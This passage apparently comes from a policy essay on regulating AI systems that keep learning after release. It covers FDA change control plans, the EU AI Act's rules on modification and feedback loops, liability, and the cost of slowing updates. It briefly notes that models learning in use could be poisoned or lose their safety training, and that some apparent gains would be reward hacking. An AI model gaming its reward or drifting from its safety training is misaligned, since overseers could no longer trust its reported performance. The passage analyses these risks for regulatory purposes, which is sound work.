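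*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers retrained Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test, and the developers checked that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

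The 2024 guidance allows automatic updates, and even devices that adapt continuously, but the FDA says these add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. It recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific, testable changes. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. Departing from the plan generally puts the device in breach of the law.

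One less prominent rule would be useful for learning agents. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device because it is similar to an existing one, it must compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. This prevents a chain of comparisons in which each version is close to the last but the final one is far from anything the FDA has examined. (A changed version can serve as the comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.)

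### How many manufacturers use these plans?

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of those plans, 72% publicly reported the three main parts and a way of notifying users, which were the four elements the researchers looked for.

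*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies' plan counts are compatible, since 28 in one year is fewer than 43 in three, but this study counted fewer devices per year than the first. In both studies, most devices had no plan.

There is even less experience with devices that learn continuously. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the US market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. Fibresolve was also locked, and its developers retrained it in a separate step. US experience therefore shows that a regulator can approve planned retraining in advance, but it provides almost no evidence about automatic updates. Counting the plans also can't show whether they prevented harm.

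A plan could suit an agent with one narrow job, such as matching invoices to payments. The developer could specify which data it would use, the lowest acceptable accuracy and the largest payment the agent could make. A plan for Composer would be much harder to write. The developer could describe the procedure, which is to retrain on users' sessions every five hours, but nobody can say in advance which abilities or habits will change. Composer isn't a medical device, so the FDA would have no authority over it anyway, and a general-purpose model doesn't become a medical device merely because people ask it about their health.

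### Europe's exception for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and access to essential services. Providers must put these systems through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). But a change to a system that continues to learn after release doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* (European Commission) adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

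Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A recruiting system that never recommends older applicants, for example, would get no evidence about how well they do the job, and retraining could confirm the bias.

These rules have not taken effect in practice. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. Providers must have their systems assessed from the same dates, so the exception for planned learning will matter little before then.

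CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European research centre, shows how an approved update can still cause problems. In its hypothetical hospital, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider improves its estimates under an approved plan. If an elderly patient's estimated risk falls from 22% to a more accurate 17%, and the alarm system treats only patients above 20% as high-risk, the patient now gets a less sensitive alarm, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Agents that use one another's work would have the same problem, and an update plan for a single agent would not reveal it.

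### Do the rules reach general-purpose models?

Articles 15(4) and 43(4) apply to high-risk systems, so they don't cover a general-purpose model itself, but they can apply to a product built on one. In another of CERRE's examples, a company uses a general-purpose system to filter job applicants and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the underlying model changed every five hours, this company would have to explain in advance changes that another company controlled, so it would probably insist on a frozen version.

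CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to judge a change against. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an agent with broad access to a company's systems started doing high-risk work that nobody had assigned to it. Simple bookkeeping doesn't obviously belong to any of the high-risk fields, so a bookkeeping agent might never need an assessment.

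The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the accompanying Code of Practice requires developers to monitor models after release. They think monitoring could help with models that learn in use, which could become unsafe through poisoning or by losing their safety training. Their argument is about policy, and they say much will depend on how developers implement continual learning.

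Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, decide which models need extra rules by how much computing power was used to train them. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that this test will work less well if models gain abilities after release. He also expects disputes over liability. If an insurance agent's ordinary use of a model gradually teaches it to discriminate, the agent caused the change but may not have known how to prevent it. This problem is greatest when each user has a separate version. In a loop like Cursor's, the developer chooses the data, trains the shared weights and releases every checkpoint, so the case for holding the developer responsible is much clearer.

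### What would caution cost?

How much a developer loses by slowing down depends on how its model learns. If each five-hour update adds 0.02 percentage points to an agent's success rate, the agent gains about 0.1 points a day. A developer whose model learns as well from old data as from new would lose little from a ten-day delay, because it would stay about one point behind a competitor that didn't wait.

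A developer that needed on-policy data would make one update every ten days instead. Even if that larger update achieved ten times as much as a small one, the agent would improve by only 0.02 points a day, and its competitor's lead would grow by more than two points a month. Real gains would not continue at a steady rate for long, and some would turn out to be reward hacking. Still, a company in this position would feel strong pressure to shorten the delay. Wilf-Townsend expects the commercial incentives for continual learning to be strong, and Cursor's frequent releases suggest he is right.

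Companies have little reason to drop version records, data validation and caps on each customer's influence, because these add little time to a cycle. Competition puts more pressure on holdbacks and long trials, which delay improvements that customers would notice and prevent harm that usually goes unseen. Computing costs add to that pressure. Xin and colleagues count models that Google trained but never released as wasted computation, and they built a predictor that could avoid up to half of this waste without reducing the number of releases. This is sensible engineering, but a working safety check also rejects some trained models, and the computation spent on those isn't wasted.

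Strict approval rules can discourage updates that a model needs. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that under current EU rules, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell medical AI that never changes, even though its accuracy declines as patients and clinical practice change. The reform would introduce change control plans like the FDA's, but these would cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee. A rule that applied to every developer would at least put careful developers at less of a disadvantage, since their competitors would also have to wait for approval.

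A developer could also use different speeds for different kinds of learning. The bookkeeping agent could record a supplier's new discount in a note within seconds, while its shared weights changed only once a month, after thorough tests. The newest checkpoint could handle drafts and other work that people can easily undo, and an older one could handle payments. The developer would then have to maintain two versions. It would also get less on-policy data about payments, so the agent would improve most slowly at the work where mistakes cost the most.
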